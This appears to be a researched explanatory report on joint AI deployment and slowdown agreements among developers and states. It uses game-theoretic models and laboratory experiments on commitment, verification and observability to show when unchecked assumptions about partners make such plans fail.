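# Joint AI deployment plans that rest on unverified assumptions about partners

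## What a joint AI deployment plan takes for granted about partners

A joint AI deployment plan is an arrangement in which several companies or states develop, test or release AI systems and each party's result depends on the others doing their share. The parties may have signed a contract or a treaty, or they may only have made public statements of similar intent. A partner is any company, contractor or state whose actions the plan relies on. Even two firms that compete for the same customers are partners in a slowdown if each slows down only because it expects the other to.

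Plans of this sort reached the newspapers in September 2026, when the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Any of them could in theory have slowed down alone at any time. But the proposals depend on the companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation, as Huamani and Chan noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On November 30, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic acted alone and delayed pre-training (the first large stage of building a model) for its next system by at least six weeks. OpenAI called for common industry standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose ground to faster ones, and said that its own pause in September had hurt its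 competitive position. OpenAI was describing its own sacrifice, so its claim should be discounted somewhat, but it is right that slowing down is worth much more when competitors do it too.

### Five kinds of partner assumption

A partner assumption is a belief about a partner that has to be true for the plan to work. One plan can contain many of these, as two small cases show. In the hold-back agreement, two developers each agree to keep a new system off the market until safeguards are ready. In the contractor test, a developer tests a system on a contractor's machines, the sort of arrangement behind some of the AI testing incidents of 2026. The developer assumes the contractor has disconnected those machines from the internet.

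To trust a partner, a developer needs to be right about at least five things: what the partner intends, what it can do, what it has already done, what it thinks the plan says, and how it will respond to others. Evidence about one of these does not settle the others.

Suppose one party to the hold-back agreement lets the other read its board minutes, which record a sincere decision to wait. The minutes are good evidence that the party intends to wait but no evidence that it can, because a cloud company that already hosts the model may have a contractual right to launch it on a fixed date.

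A partner's ability to take a precaution is, in turn, weak evidence that it did so. The contractor may show in March that it can isolate its test machines, but this does little to establish that anybody disconnected them when the developer ran its test in June.

In June, the developer sends an engineer, who finds a firewall rule in place. The rule blocks incoming traffic, which is all the contractor believes the contract requires, but the developer meant outgoing traffic as well. The engineer's check of the contractor's work found no problem, but the plan still failed because the contractor understood the contract differently from the developer.

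Even carefully written commitments can easily cause misunderstandings of this kind. Along with its delay, Anthropic announced an experimental 14-day period in which it will not use a newly trained model for research on making later models more capable. The rule applies to models that advance the AI frontier. A rival that adopted the same rule might take the frontier to mean the industry's best model or its own best model, and the two readings would cover different systems. An older example is OpenAI's 2018 commitment, cited in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to artificial general intelligence first. Another developer could hardly know in advance whether it qualified.

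Two developers could settle every term in the hold-back agreement and still not know what the other will do if a third company releases a comparable system next week. They could address this assumption about reactions by each showing the other a standing instruction to keep waiting for sixty days after any such release. But the instruction covers only future conduct, so it wouldn't reveal that one of them may have already given the system to selected customers a month ago.

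The five kinds of assumption also differ in what evidence can support them. A completed act usually leaves records, such as logs or invoices. A partner can confirm an intention and change it the next day, and nobody can observe a reaction before the event that prompts it. A plan that relies mostly on what partners have done is therefore easier to check than one that relies on what they would do.

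### When a belief about the partner decides the outcome

Whether a mistaken belief does any damage depends on what each party stands to gain and lose. Game theorists put these gains and losses in a payoff table, and the one that fits the hold-back agreement most naturally is the stag hunt. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, while a hare runs past that any of them could catch alone. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) assigns payoffs to the story: 4 for hunting deer together, 0 for hunting deer alone, and 3 for chasing the hare, whatever the other hunter does. Here are the same payoffs for a developer deciding whether to hold back:

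| Developer's payoff | Partner holds back | Partner goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Go ahead | 3 | 3 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. This game has two equilibria, one where both developers hold back and one where both go ahead. If both hold back, a developer who goes ahead alone drops from 4 to 3. If both go ahead, a developer who stops alone drops from 3 to 0. Both developers prefer the equilibrium where they hold back. The standard term for ending up in the worse equilibrium, used in *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (Avramopoulos, 2016), is a coordination failure. It can happen without anyone being greedy or stupid, because each party is doing the best it can given what it expects of the other.

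Holding back is worthwhile for a developer only if the partner is at least 75 percent likely to hold back too. Let *p* be that probability. Holding back yields 4 if the partner also holds back and 0 otherwise, so its average payoff is 4*p*. Going ahead yields 3 for certain, so 4*p* must be at least 3. A developer that has no idea what the partner will do, and treats the two possibilities as equally likely, expects 2 from holding back and goes ahead. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, finds the same threshold in a population whose members copy whichever strategy does better. Deer hunting spreads if more than 75 percent already hunt deer and dies out below that.

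Changing one payoff turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, but if all defect, all are worse off than if they had cooperated. If a developer that goes ahead while its partner waits captures the whole market, it gets 5 instead of 3. Going ahead is then better whether the partner waits (5 against 4) or goes ahead (3 against 0). The only equilibrium is for both to go ahead and get 3 each, although both would get 4 if they waited.

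In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by going ahead whatever it believes about its partner, even if it is certain the partner will wait. The argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a paper on cooperation between artificial agents, attributes defection in a stag hunt to fear that the other player will defect, and in a prisoner's dilemma to both fear and greed. Showing a developer that its partner is holding back removes the fear, but countering the greed requires changing the payoffs, for example with a fine.

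The two developers may have different payoffs, which makes the problem worse than either table shows. Suppose one developer has the stag hunt payoffs, but its partner would get 5 by going ahead alone. The partner will go ahead whatever the first developer does. If the first developer knows this, it will go ahead too, although it would gladly have waited for a partner with the same payoffs as its own. So a developer's belief about what its partner intends depends on a belief about how much the partner gains by breaking the agreement.

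### Which game are AI developers playing?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a stag hunt, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. On this view, the dangers of racing (war, loss of control, the collapse of democratic checks at home) are so great that each state would prefer mutual restraint even to winning. Much of the disagreement among researchers is over whether states would have that preference. A government that thinks it could win safely has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, even if it is wrong about the danger, and will race whatever its rival does.

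Other papers start from the opposite assumption. In the race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an unsafe move pays more than a safe one in each round, whatever the rival does. It advances a company by 1.5 units instead of 1, but adds to the risk that the company loses everything at the end of the race. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Such labels are loose, however. Cobben, Huang and colleagues had a language model match AI risks from a public catalogue to six standard games, and the 604 risks that involved real strategic interaction fitted an average of three games each. They had asked the model to match inclusively, so the figure somewhat overstates the ambiguity, but it is still a reason to be wary of treating AI competition as simply one game or the other.

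Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In Skyrms's example, two cooperators get 2 each per round, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. After every round there is a 60 percent chance of another. Each player either always defects or plays "trigger", which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for good. Two trigger players expect a total of 5 each, and two constant defectors expect 2.5 each. When a constant defector meets a trigger player, the defector expects 4.5 and the trigger player 1.5. The game is now a stag hunt because each player does best by matching the other's strategy, whether that is trigger (5 versus 4.5) or constant defection (2.5 versus 1.5).

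The problem remains because, by the same arithmetic as before, a player should adopt the trigger strategy only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other has adopted it too. The strategy also depends on each player noticing a defection before the next round. Hunters in a story notice automatically, but AI developers may not notice at all.

The case for checking partners in a joint AI plan is strongest when the parties would rather hold back together than break away alone, or when they expect to deal with each other again and can see what happened last time. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* points out that developers sometimes fail to cooperate only because they misjudge the payoffs of cooperating and defecting, and so think they are in a prisoner's dilemma when they are in a stag hunt. This is another reason for developers to find out which situation they are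 in.

### How sure is sure enough

The 75 percent threshold in the worked example depends on its payoffs. A developer loses 3 by holding back when its partner goes ahead, and gains 1 by holding back when its partner does too. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the two, or 3/(3+1). If holding back together were worth 10 instead of 4, the gain would be 7 and the threshold would fall to 30 percent. If holding back alone were also a disaster worth −18, the loss would be 21 and the threshold would return to 75 percent.

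Katzke and Futerman argue that because mutual restraint is so much better than a race, a state needs only modest confidence in its rival, and verification could be far from perfect. Their payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a race, 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for the one it leaves behind. (These match their text only if the column player's payoff is read first in their table.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is even 11 percent sure that the other will. But they also imagine a United States that sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of its own system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and that regards the two outcomes as equally bad. That United States would build, and would need to be at least 90 percent sure of Chinese restraint before stopping made sense. Both sets of numbers are illustrations, not estimates, but far-from-perfect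 verification would be enough only in the first case. Planners therefore can't decide how reliable verification must be until they have carefully considered how bad it would be to be the only one to stop.

The more partners a plan has, the more reliable each one must be. If the plan fails unless every partner does its share, and the partners act independently, the probability that they all do their share is the product of their individual probabilities. That product has to reach 75 percent.

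| Number of partners | How likely each must be to hold back | Chance that all do if each is 75% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 87% | 56% |
| 4 | 93% | 32% |
| 10 | 97% | 6% |

A level of trust that is just enough for one partner is far too low for four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lake that a single polluter would spoil. If each resident is as likely as not to cooperate, only "a very trusting fool" would think it rational to cooperate. David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows the other's mind and sees that the project will end if he fails to do his part. For a thousand people, he thought, such an agreement was "difficult, and indeed impossible". With the payoffs above, each of the thousand would have to be 99.97 percent reliable.

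Some plans can tolerate a defection better than others. If restraint by three of four developers would achieve most of the benefit, one defection does not make the others' restraint worthless, and the plan requires less confidence in each partner. Planners who can design an agreement this way can rely less on assumptions about partners without having to verify them.

### Partners who fail together

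The multiplication above works only if the partners' failures are independent, and often they are not. Two contractors may run the same isolation software, two developers may rent machines from the same cloud company, and several governments may rely on the same intelligence report. Their failures are then correlated, meaning that one partner's failure makes another's more likely.

Suppose two contractors use the same supplier's isolation software, which fails 5 percent of the time and causes both contractors to fail when it does. Each contractor also has a separate 5 percent chance of making a mistake. Each contractor's own record would show a success rate of about 90 percent. If two contractors with that record failed independently, both would succeed about 81 percent of the time and both would fail about 1 percent of the time. With the shared software, both succeed about 86 percent of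 the time and both fail about 5 percent of the time.

Correlation therefore slightly helps a plan that needs every partner to succeed, because the failures bunch together on the same days. It greatly hurts a plan that keeps the second contractor as a backup for the first, because the two are now five times as likely to fail together. The developer has to ask what the contractors share, since each would look exactly as reliable as before if inspected separately.

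A developer can become too confident about a partner by treating reports that share a source as independent. Say a developer thinks it 60 percent likely that a partner is holding back, and a source that is right 80 percent of the time reports that it is. The probability rises to 86 percent. A second, independent source of the same quality raises it to 96 percent, but if the second source merely repeats the first, it stays at 86, even if the repetition feels like confirmation. In a plan with four independent partners, where the probability for each must reach 93 percent to justify holding back, the developer should hold back at 96 percent and go ahead at 86.

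A false report that reaches several partners at once is even worse. If two developers both read that a third has broken the agreement, each may go ahead, which gives the other real evidence that the agreement has collapsed, even though no one had broken it before the report. In a stag hunt, this is enough to move everyone from the good equilibrium to the bad one, where no party gains by going back alone.

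### Seeing, revising, committing and verifying

So far the developers have had to choose once, without knowing what the others would do. Real developers learn about each other and change course. Observability is how accurately and how soon one party learns what another has done. The delay before it learns is called the detection lag. If rivals needed two months to find out whether a company had put off a training run, a six-week delay would be over before they could tell whether it had happened. A 14-day waiting period would require even faster detection. The lag also affects partners' incentives, since a firm has more reason to break away if it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) derives this result in a mathematical model of two such firms.

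Revision means changing a move after making or announcing it. A company that postpones a training run can easily revise that decision by starting the run the next day. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is irreversible in practice because anyone may have copied them. Being able to revise helps a developer that discovers it is holding back alone, because it can stop losing ground, but it also makes the developer's promise to hold back less reassuring to others.

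A commitment is a move or promise that its maker cannot undo, or can undo only by giving something up. Public statements are weak commitments because a company that breaks one loses only some credibility. In the hold-back agreement, the most useful form would probably be a conditional promise, under which a developer binds itself to wait if, and only if, the other does. If both developers can make such a promise binding, they have no reason to fear each other. It is less clear that they can do so when the stakes are high. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to a state's survival.

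Verification is gathering evidence, beyond the partner's word, that a partner assumption is true. Katzke and Futerman distinguish it from commitment, which changes a party's payoffs so that keeping the agreement is in its interest. Verification changes only what the parties know, which is enough for cooperation in a stag hunt but useless by itself in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Parties can also verify the wrong assumption. A developer that verifies its contractor's equipment gains evidence about the contractor's ability, but its added confidence is misplaced if the weak point was how the contractor interpreted the word "isolated".

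Anyone who wants to rely on a joint plan needs evidence on three questions:

- When do unchecked assumptions about partners sink a plan, and when does it survive them?
- What changes when partners can see each other's moves and revise their own?
- Which checks help, and with which of the five kinds of assumption?

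## Seeing and revising a partner's move: simple games and laboratory tests

The stag hunt becomes easy if one developer moves first and its partner can see the move before choosing. A partner that sees the other hold back does best by holding back too. The first mover can predict this, so it holds back. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) sets two conditions for this kind of commitment to work. The mover must be unable to take the move back, and the other side must learn of it reliably. AI developers can rarely meet either condition in full, so a joint plan depends on how much a visible first move still helps when they meet the conditions only in part.

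### What a little noise does to a first move

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, kept the first move irreversible but made the second player's information about it slightly unreliable. The players in his example could be two firms in the same market. The leader moves first and builds either an oversized factory (S) or a normal one (C). The follower then either cuts its output to make room (s) or keeps it up (c). The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

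| | Follower plays s | Follower plays c |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the two firms choose at the same time, the leader plays C, because C pays more than S whatever the follower does (6 against 5, or 4 against 3). The follower knows this and plays c, which gives it 4 instead of 3, so both firms end up with 4.

If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, it prefers s after S (2 against 1) and c after C (4 against 3). The leader therefore gets 5 from S and 4 from C, so it plays S. Being seen raises the leader's payoff by 1 and lowers the follower's by 2, unlike in the stag hunt, where commitment helps both players.

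Suppose next that the follower gets a report of the leader's choice that is right 99 percent of the time. Bagwell looked for equilibria in pure strategies, meaning those in which nobody chooses at random. The leader cannot play S in such an equilibrium. The follower would expect S, so it would treat any report of C as an error and play s regardless. The leader would then gain by switching to C, which brings 6 instead of 5. If the leader plays C in equilibrium, the follower dismisses any report of S as an error and plays c. The leader then has no reason to switch, because C brings 4 and S would bring 3. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is therefore the one where both get 4, and the argument is the same if the report is wrong one time in a million.

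The leader's advantage came entirely from the follower's reaction to what it saw, and a follower that is already certain of the leader's move doesn't react to evidence. A small charge for looking removes the leader's advantage just as a small error does. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, such a charge makes the equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower could see nothing. A follower that feels sure of the leader's move won't pay to check it, and a leader that expects no check has no reason to keep to the move. The same logic would apply to a plan in which each developer may inspect its partner at its own expense but trusts it too much to do so.

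The consequences are milder for the hold-back agreement. Bagwell's general result is that with any noise, the pure equilibria are the same as when both sides choose at once. On this theory, developers with a slightly unreliable view of a partner face the same equilibria as developers with no view. The stag hunt has two, mutual restraint and a mutual race, so restraint is still possible, but so is the race that perfect visibility had ruled out.

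### Why the follower has to keep some doubt

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ignoring equilibria in which players do randomise. Bagwell's game always has one of these close to the first-mover outcome when the noise is small.

With reports that are 99 percent accurate, the leader in this equilibrium plays S 99 percent of the time and C 1 percent of the time. In 10,000 games, it plays S 9,900 times, producing 99 false reports of C, and plays C 100 times, producing 99 true ones. A report of C is therefore equally likely to be true or false. The follower gains 1 by guessing right in either case, so after a report of C it is indifferent between its two moves, and it plays s about 49 percent of the time. After a report of S, it always plays s.

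The leader must also expect the same payoff from either move. If it plays S, the follower plays s in 99.5 percent of cases and the leader earns 3 + 2 × 0.995, or about 4.99. If it plays C, the follower plays s in 49.5 percent of cases and the leader earns 4 + 2 × 0.495, which is also 4.99. The leader is therefore willing to play C occasionally, which gives the follower a reason to read the reports.

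Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed what happens as the reports become less accurate. The equilibrium with frequent commitment exists as long as the reports are at least 75 percent accurate. The trust threshold in the stag hunt is also 75 percent, but this is a coincidence. Playing S instead of C lowers the leader's payoff by 1, while getting the follower to play s raises it by 2, so S is worthwhile only if it makes the follower at least 50 percentage points more likely to play s. A follower that always obeys a 75 percent accurate report plays s 75 percent of the time after S and 25 percent of the time after C, a difference of exactly 50 points.

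There are exceptions in larger games. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that with more players and little noise, play can usually still come close to some outcome of the perfectly visible game, though not necessarily the one the leader wants. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found that the reply fails when the leader can act only by buying an essential input from a supplier that sets its own price. AI developers buy chips and computing time from a few such suppliers, so this exception could well apply to them.

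*How the value of information shapes the value of commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) offers a more practical defence of commitment. Bagwell's result requires a follower who is certain what the leader will do, but real followers nearly always have some doubt about the leader's aims or good sense. That doubt gives the follower a reason to look at the leader's move, which in turn gives the leader a reason to commit to a move the follower can see.

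They also analysed games in which the follower sees the leader's move either perfectly or not at all, and the leader doesn't know which. In their example, a leader that the follower sees at least three-quarters of the time can commit in a pure equilibrium and earns 7 instead of 6. With Bagwell's payoffs, half the time would be enough, because a leader that secretly switched from S to C would get 4 if the follower saw it and 6 if not, which at even odds averages to the 5 it gets from S. In these games, occasional inspections that leave no doubt support a commitment that constant reports with 99 percent accuracy can support only with randomised play. This gives partners with a limited inspection budget a reason to spend it on a few conclusive visits.

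### What followers do in the laboratory

At 1 percent noise, theory allows the leader to play S almost always, almost never or never. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play the game for money to find out which would happen. The payoffs kept Bagwell's structure. The leader earned 4.80 German marks in the first-mover outcome, 3.20 in the outcome without commitment, and 1.60 if it committed and the follower didn't give way.

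Huck and Müller divided 120 economics students into three groups of forty, half of them leaders and half followers. In one group, followers saw the leader's choice perfectly. In the other two, they got a report of it that was 99 percent or 90 percent accurate. To produce these reports, the leader wrote its choice on a sticker, put it inside an envelope and drew one of a hundred numbered chips to determine whether the choice written on the outside would be true. Everyone played five rounds, always against a new opponent, and learned the truth after each round. Because play in the noisiest version was still changing in the fifth round, Huck and Müller recruited another 22 students for ten rounds at 90 percent accuracy.

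| Round | Perfect view: leaders playing S (of 20) | 99% accurate (of 20) | 90% accurate (of 20) | 90% accurate, long session (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| 10 | – | – | – | 9 |

Experienced leaders kept their advantage. In the long session, the same nine of the eleven leaders played S in each of the last three rounds. Followers mostly believed the report in the envelope. They played c in response to only 16 of the 212 reports of S in the noisy sessions, about 8 percent, compared with 10 percent among followers who had seen S directly. Leaders noticed that followers believed the reports, and they committed more often.

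Oddly, commitment was less common with a perfect view than with a 99 percent accurate one. Huck and Müller attribute this largely to boredom, saying that the students had understood the game after two rounds and some started experimenting. They may be right, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four levels of signal quality and again finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. A follow-up, Müller's *The quality of the signal matters*, ruled out the alternative explanation that followers gave way simply because they knew the leader had moved first. Müller attributes their behavior to the accuracy of the signal.

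Players also have to learn that a commitment works only if the other side knows about it. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) had 254 students in Copenhagen bargain over 100 points. Players A and B each named a demand, and both got nothing if the demands came to more than 100. If B can see A's demand before answering, A can demand 99 and leave B to choose between 1 and 0. B does better by committing not to look, provided A knows it, because an even split is then the obvious solution. Many B players needed practice to learn this. Fewer than 40 percent refused to look at first, but more than 85 percent did towards the end of the fifteen rounds. When A couldn't find out whether B had committed, only 18 percent of B players refused on average.

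### When confirmations never settle the matter

The sender of a message may need to know that it arrived, and the receiver may need to know that the sender knows. Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989 shows how badly coordination can fail when messages might not arrive. The game can be adapted to two developers who have agreed to halt their work together if a safety test fails, when only one of them, the tester, sees the result.

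The test fails 20 percent of the time. After a failure, each developer gains 2 if both halt, but a developer that halts alone loses 3. A developer that halts after a pass also loses 3, and one that carries on always gets 0. When the test fails, the tester's computer automatically sends a message to the partner's. The partner's computer confirms it, the tester's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost. Each developer knows only what its own computer has sent and received.

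- A partner with no message thinks it 99.75 percent likely that the test was passed, and carries on.
- A tester that has sent a message and received no confirmation knows that either its message or the reply got lost. The chance that its own message got lost is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0099), or 50.25 percent, and then the partner is carrying on. Halting would bring the tester at best 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 3, or about −0.5. It carries on, although it knows that the test failed.
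- A partner that has confirmed the message and heard nothing more is in the same position. It thinks it 50.25 percent likely that its confirmation got lost, in which case the tester is carrying on for the reason just given. So the partner carries on as well.

The same argument applies for any number of messages. Even after fifty confirmations, when each developer knows that the other knows about the failure, and so on through many levels, neither halts.

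Rubinstein himself didn't expect people to behave like this. The proof starts from the case in which no message has arrived and works up one step at a time. A person who has received twenty messages knows that case is far away and doesn't usually reason by mathematical induction. Huck and Müller's followers, who treated a 90 percent accurate envelope as fully accurate, probably wouldn't be troubled by a missing twenty-first confirmation either. But this objection depends on human psychology, so it is less reassuring if the parties are advised by people or machines that can follow the whole chain of reasoning.

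Even perfect reasoners can coordinate on a halt if the developers agree that the tester will send one message and nobody will reply. After a failure, the tester halts because its partner will too unless the message gets lost, and its expected payoff is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 3, or 1.95. A partner that gets the message knows the tester is halting, so it halts. Always carrying on is still an equilibrium, but no longer the only one. In the original game, the machines were supposed to reply, so a missing reply gave a machine reason to doubt that its partner would halt. Developers planning a joint halt should therefore agree in advance which message will be the last, and who will bear the small risk that it doesn't arrive.

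### The weakest link

With more than two parties, each has to worry about the least reliable of the others. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil studied this in 1990 with the minimum-effort game. Every player picks an effort level from 1 to 7, pays for it, and earns a reward that depends on the lowest effort in the group. *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game* (Deck and Nikiforakis, 2012) later used the game with the following payoffs (three of the seven levels are shown).

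| Own effort | Lowest effort in group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.65 | $0.90 | $0.15 |
| 4 | – | $1.20 | $0.45 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.75 |

This is a stag hunt with more players and more levels. Everyone choosing 7 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 1. Suppose that either all the others will choose 7 or at least one will choose 1. A player should then pick 7 over 1 if the chance that all the others will choose 7 is at least 40 percent. If partners choose independently, each must be at least 83 percent likely to choose 7 when there are five of them, and at least 94 percent likely when there are fourteen.

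Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil ran the game with seven groups of 14 to 16 students. Students chose without seeing the others' choices, but after every round the group learned the lowest effort anyone had chosen. Many students started with high effort, but the minimum fell to 1 in every group and stayed there through the tenth round. Pairs of students who kept the same partner mostly reached an effort of 7. Some subjects thought 7 too risky, and in a group of fifteen, one such subject is enough to lower the minimum.

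Deck and Nikiforakis tested whether seeing the other players' choices would help. They put 180 students into thirty groups of six for ten rounds. Each round lasted 60 seconds, and players could change their effort as often as they liked, but only the final level counted. In ten groups, everyone could see all five others throughout the round. In another ten, the players formed a circle and each could see only two neighbours. The last ten groups saw nothing until the round was over.

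| What players saw during the round | Groups that reached 7 together (of 10) | Average minimum effort, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| All five others | 8 | 5.7 |
| Two neighbours | 4 | 4.0 |
| Nobody | 5 | 3.3 |

Seeing everybody helped a great deal, but seeing two people out of five helped little or not at all. These estimates are rough because each condition had only ten groups. Over all ten rounds, the difference in minimum effort between full and partial sight is on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the difference between partial sight and none is well short of it (p = 0.323).

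Deck and Nikiforakis had expected information to travel around the circle. A player who sees a neighbour at 7 might infer that the neighbour's other neighbour is at 7 too, but can't be sure, because the neighbour might be at 7 to encourage someone who is still at 1. Similarly, a developer that watches one partner wait can't tell whether that partner has seen the others wait or is only hoping they will.

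When players learn each other's choices also seems to matter. Deck and Nikiforakis list four earlier studies in which players learned everyone's choices only after the round. Two found that this information reduced coordination failure, and two, including one by Van Huyck and his colleagues, found that it did not.

### When revising helps and when it empties a promise

Players in Deck and Nikiforakis's experiment could drop from 7 to 1 at any moment before the 60 seconds were up, so the effort shown on the screen was not binding. It still helped them coordinate because of the payoffs. If everyone else is at 7, a player who drops to 6 gets $1.50 instead of $1.65. A player who shows 7 and intends to keep it therefore has no reason to change if the others stay at 7, and the others know that.

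In such a game, the freedom to revise makes it safe to go first. A player who must choose once and picks 7 gives up a guaranteed 75 cents and can end up with 15. If choices can be revised for 60 seconds, the same player can show 7 for a while, see whether the others follow, and choose a lower number if they don't. *The effect of continuous-time cheap talk in the experimental minimum effort game* similarly reports that groups whose members could constantly change their own messages and watch one another's reached higher effort than groups with a single round of messages.

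Freedom to revise creates a risk near the deadline. In each of the two groups that failed despite seeing everything, one person seems to have caused the failure by lowering their effort shortly before time ran out, when the others could hardly respond.

Unlike a player at 7, Bagwell's leader would want to change its move. Once the follower has played s, the leader can get 6 instead of 5 by switching from S to C. If the leader is free to switch, the follower will play c even when it sees S clearly. A useful test for any announced move is therefore whether the party that made it would still want to keep to it after the others had responded. Restraint passes this test in the stag hunt but fails it in the prisoner's dilemma, where a developer whose partner is waiting gets 5 by going ahead and 4 by waiting.

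Experiments with prisoner's dilemma incentives fit this pattern fairly well. Dorsey (1992), as summarised by Deck and Nikiforakis, let people watch one another's contributions to a common fund as they made them. In some versions they could only raise their contributions, and in others they could also lower them. Watching generally increased contributions, but the effect was significant only when people couldn't take money back and the fund paid out nothing unless it reached a set total. People needn't fear a last-minute defection if nobody can withdraw money, and even a small contribution can determine whether the fund reaches its minimum.

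Quick reactions can replace binding moves if the rewards build up continuously. According to Deck and Nikiforakis, Friedman and Oprea found near-maximal cooperation in such a prisoner's dilemma in 2010. To see why, suppose the hold-back payoffs of 5, 4 and 3 accrue every second. A player who breaks away gains 1 a second until the partner reacts, then loses 1 a second. If the partner needs two seconds to react, breaking away leaves the player better off only in the last four seconds of the game. For AI developers, the reaction time includes the time needed to detect that a partner has broken away, which may be months.

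Cooperation is harder but still possible when only each player's final choice counts. Kamada and Kandori (2020), in *Revision Games*, studied players who prepare an action in advance and then get chances to change it at random moments until a deadline, while watching each other throughout. They worked out exactly when cooperation can last. A player who defects early gives the others time to respond in kind, and one who waits too long may never get another chance to move.

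All of this assumes that partners can see a revision. If they can't, the value of a promise depends on the chance that it binds. Frechette (2017) presented an experiment that makes this chance explicit. A sender announces a rule for what message it will send about the colour of a ball, and the receiver sees the rule. The sender then learns the colour and may secretly revise the rule. With probability ρ the message follows the announced rule anyway, and otherwise it follows the secret revision. The promise is fully binding at ρ = 1 and not binding at all at ρ = 0. In the hold-back agreement, a developer that expects its partner to go ahead whenever it secretly can should hold back only if ρ is at least 75 percent. The partner's announcement would read the same at any value of ρ, so the developer has to look for whatever prevents the partner from changing course.

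### How far student behaviour carries over

Most participants in these experiments were students playing for small sums. They earned about 25 marks each for up to 75 minutes in Huck and Müller's experiment, about $10 on top of a $7 fee in Deck and Nikiforakis's, and about $31 in all in Poulsen and Roos's. The worst result of a round was a small payment or none, whereas a company that holds back alone may lose its market, and a state that does so may fear for its security.

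The experiments are useful despite their small stakes, because Bagwell's and Rubinstein's arguments apply to rational players at any stakes. If people who understand the game and want the money behave otherwise, that is evidence against the arguments as descriptions of behaviour. Nothing suggests that company directors or ministers would treat a 99 percent accurate report as worthless.

But there are signs that higher stakes would make leaders more cautious. The two holdouts in Huck and Müller's long session said afterwards that they had found S too risky. They settled for at least 3.20 marks to avoid the risk of getting 1.60. If a difference of 1.60 marks deterred two leaders out of eleven, the prospect of losing a business would probably deter at least as large a share.

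Experience may be a bigger problem than money, because the findings in favour of commitment come from players who had several rounds to learn. In the first round at 90 percent accuracy, only 10 of the 31 leaders in the two sessions played S, which is closer to Bagwell's prediction than to his critics'. Companies deal with each other repeatedly, but a decision to hold back the most capable system yet built may come up only once in that form, so the first rounds are the better guide to it.

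In the laboratory, the leader also could not influence the signal in the envelope. A numbered chip caused the errors, and followers knew the exact error rate. A developer that is thinking of breaking an agreement can try to influence what its partners see, and none of the experiments on noisy first moves tests this.

These games give no reason to think that employing analysts would help companies and states coordinate better than undergraduates. Careful reasoning destroyed the value of commitment in Bagwell's game and prevented the joint halt in Rubinstein's. *The Fragility of Commitment* likewise finds that commitment regains its value once the model allows players to be less than fully rational. More sophisticated partners might therefore need better evidence from one another than students did.

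### Committing in stages

A promise can bind the parties partly. Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, analysed a game in which two players can give up options in stages before they act. In each period, the players simultaneously choose whether to permanently rule out some of their own actions for a small payoff penalty, give up the right to rule out any more, or wait. When every player who still has the right to rule out actions stops using it, they play the game with the actions that remain.

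In the stag hunt, this leaves joint restraint as the only equilibrium outcome, if we consider only equilibria without randomisation in the commitment stages. Suppose committing lowers a developer's payoff by 0.1. A developer that expects both to go ahead, for 3 each, can permanently rule out going ahead. Its partner sees this and holds back too, because it prefers 4 to 3, and the developer ends up with 3.9. So a developer can always avoid the outcome where both go ahead if its partner hasn't committed to going ahead. The partner has no reason to make that commitment, because if the other developer will go ahead anyway, the partner can do the same without losing the 0.1.

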